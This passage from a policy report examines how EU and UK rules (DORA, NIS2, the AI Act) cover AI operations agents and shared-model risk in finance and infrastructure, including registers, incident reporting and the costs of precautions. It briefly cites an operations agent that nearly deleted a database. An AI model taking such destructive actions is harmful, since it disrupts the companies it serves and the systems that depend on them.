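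The EU may act first. Officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that dedicated AI developers would probably come under direct supervision through DORA, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). DORA would cover these developers only because banks use their models.

Two other EU laws apply outside finance. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, covers cloud providers and essential services such as energy, transport and health. The AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models and also requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents.

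| Rules | Model developers | Operations agents | Firms outside finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None on the first list, but officials expect to add some | Indirectly, through the duties of banks and their suppliers | No |
| UK critical third parties | No specialist developer so far | Only as part of a supplier's critical service | No |
| NIS2 | Not as a category | Indirectly, through the duties of the organisations that run them | Yes |
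| EU AI Act | Yes | Depends on the use | Yes |

The EU AI Act fits operations agents poorly. Its strictest rules for AI in critical digital infrastructure apply to "safety components", and the Act's example is a fire alarm system in a cloud data centre. Those rules may not cover an agent that restarts servers. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports that the EU has also revised the timetable for complying with the Act.

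Reed and colleagues argue that regulators may lack the expertise to spot risks across many companies' agents, and that the developers might have to do this analysis themselves. They also cite a review for the FCA that recommended using AI agents for supervision. Supervisory agents could catch patterns that no single bank would see, but they might miss the same mistakes as the banks' agents if they ran on the same model.

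### Disclosing suppliers and reporting incidents

Regulators can't measure shared dependence unless companies disclose whom they depend on. DORA's registers are the most useful existing tool for this, and Linklaters reports that UK financial firms will have to give regulators more detail about their suppliers from 2027. To be useful for AI agents, a register would need to record which model and version each agent uses, where the model runs and what the agent may change. Otherwise, two banks that buy agents from different vendors would look independent even if both vendors rented the same model. A complete register would also help attackers, so regulators would have to keep it secure.

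Incident reporting rules can also miss correlated failures. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, but each organisation decides whether its own incident is significant. If a flaw in a shared model disrupts a thousand companies for half an hour each, every one of them might reasonably decide not to report it, and regulators would not see the pattern. The AI Act counts disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible". Most large cloud outages have been serious but would not meet that test, because engineers reversed them within a day.

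Trout and colleagues propose requiring companies to disclose severe AI incidents, much as American rules require listed companies to disclose cyber attacks. For less severe incidents, they suggest a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's system for reports from pilots and other aviation staff. Many of these authors work for insurers or AI companies, which would benefit from the data, but regulators and researchers would too.

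Anonymity matters because companies have reasons not to monitor their agents closely. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces evidence a regulator can use against a company, while minimal monitoring lets it claim ignorance. A company whose agent almost deleted a database would help others by investigating and reporting the near miss, but it might prefer not to investigate if the report could lead to a fine.

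### Who pays for precautions that protect others

Unlike a backup, which mostly protects the company that pays for it, other precautions mostly protect everyone else. For example, if a bank switches from a popular model to a less common one, a joint failure would be slightly smaller for all the other companies, but the bank alone bears any loss of quality.

Suppose a bank could switch from a popular model to a less common one, whose additional mistakes would cost it $20,000 a year. The switch would reduce the expected cost of joint failures by $50,000 a year, spread evenly over a thousand companies, including the bank. The switch is worth making for the group, but the bank's share of the benefit is only $50 a year. A well-run bank would therefore keep the popular model, and the other 999 companies would do the same because they face the same incentive.

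Someone with a stake in many companies has a better reason to act. An insurer that bears the losses of half of the thousand companies would save $25,000 a year if the bank switched, so it could cover the bank's $20,000 cost and still save money. An insurer with a tenth of them would save only $5,000, too little to justify paying. Trout and colleagues similarly describe parts of the insurance system for AI agents as public goods that the industry has to build together. Cloud providers are also well placed to act, because they can require random delays or charge more for sudden surges.

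Governments could require the precautions instead, but rules might entrench the largest providers. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take less than 0.01% of AWS's annual revenue but 10% of the revenue of a provider that earns $100 million. So far, the UK and EU have avoided much of this problem by directly overseeing only suppliers they consider critical. UK regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

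The rules could help the large providers if banks treated official oversight as a mark of quality and avoided everyone else. The FCA tries to discourage this by stressing that designation is not the same as authorisation. Competition law may also counteract this advantage. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) described a draft plan to bring both providers under the Digital Markets Act, which is meant to stop dominant platforms from shutting out rivals. Reed and colleagues warn that different countries' rules can overlap or conflict, and only big companies can easily afford to follow them all. The concern is reasonable, although Microsoft funded their project.

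Rules could also slow automation that makes outages shorter. Suppose a law required human approval for every change an agent makes, and this added ten minutes to each of a company's 100 minor incidents a year, or about 17 hours of disruption in total. If the approvals also prevented one 24-hour outage every five years, they would save only 4.8 hours a year, and the company would be worse off. If the law covered only deletions and changes that affect many systems at once, perhaps five of the 100 incidents, the delay would fall to 50 minutes a year, and the approvals could still prevent the long outage.
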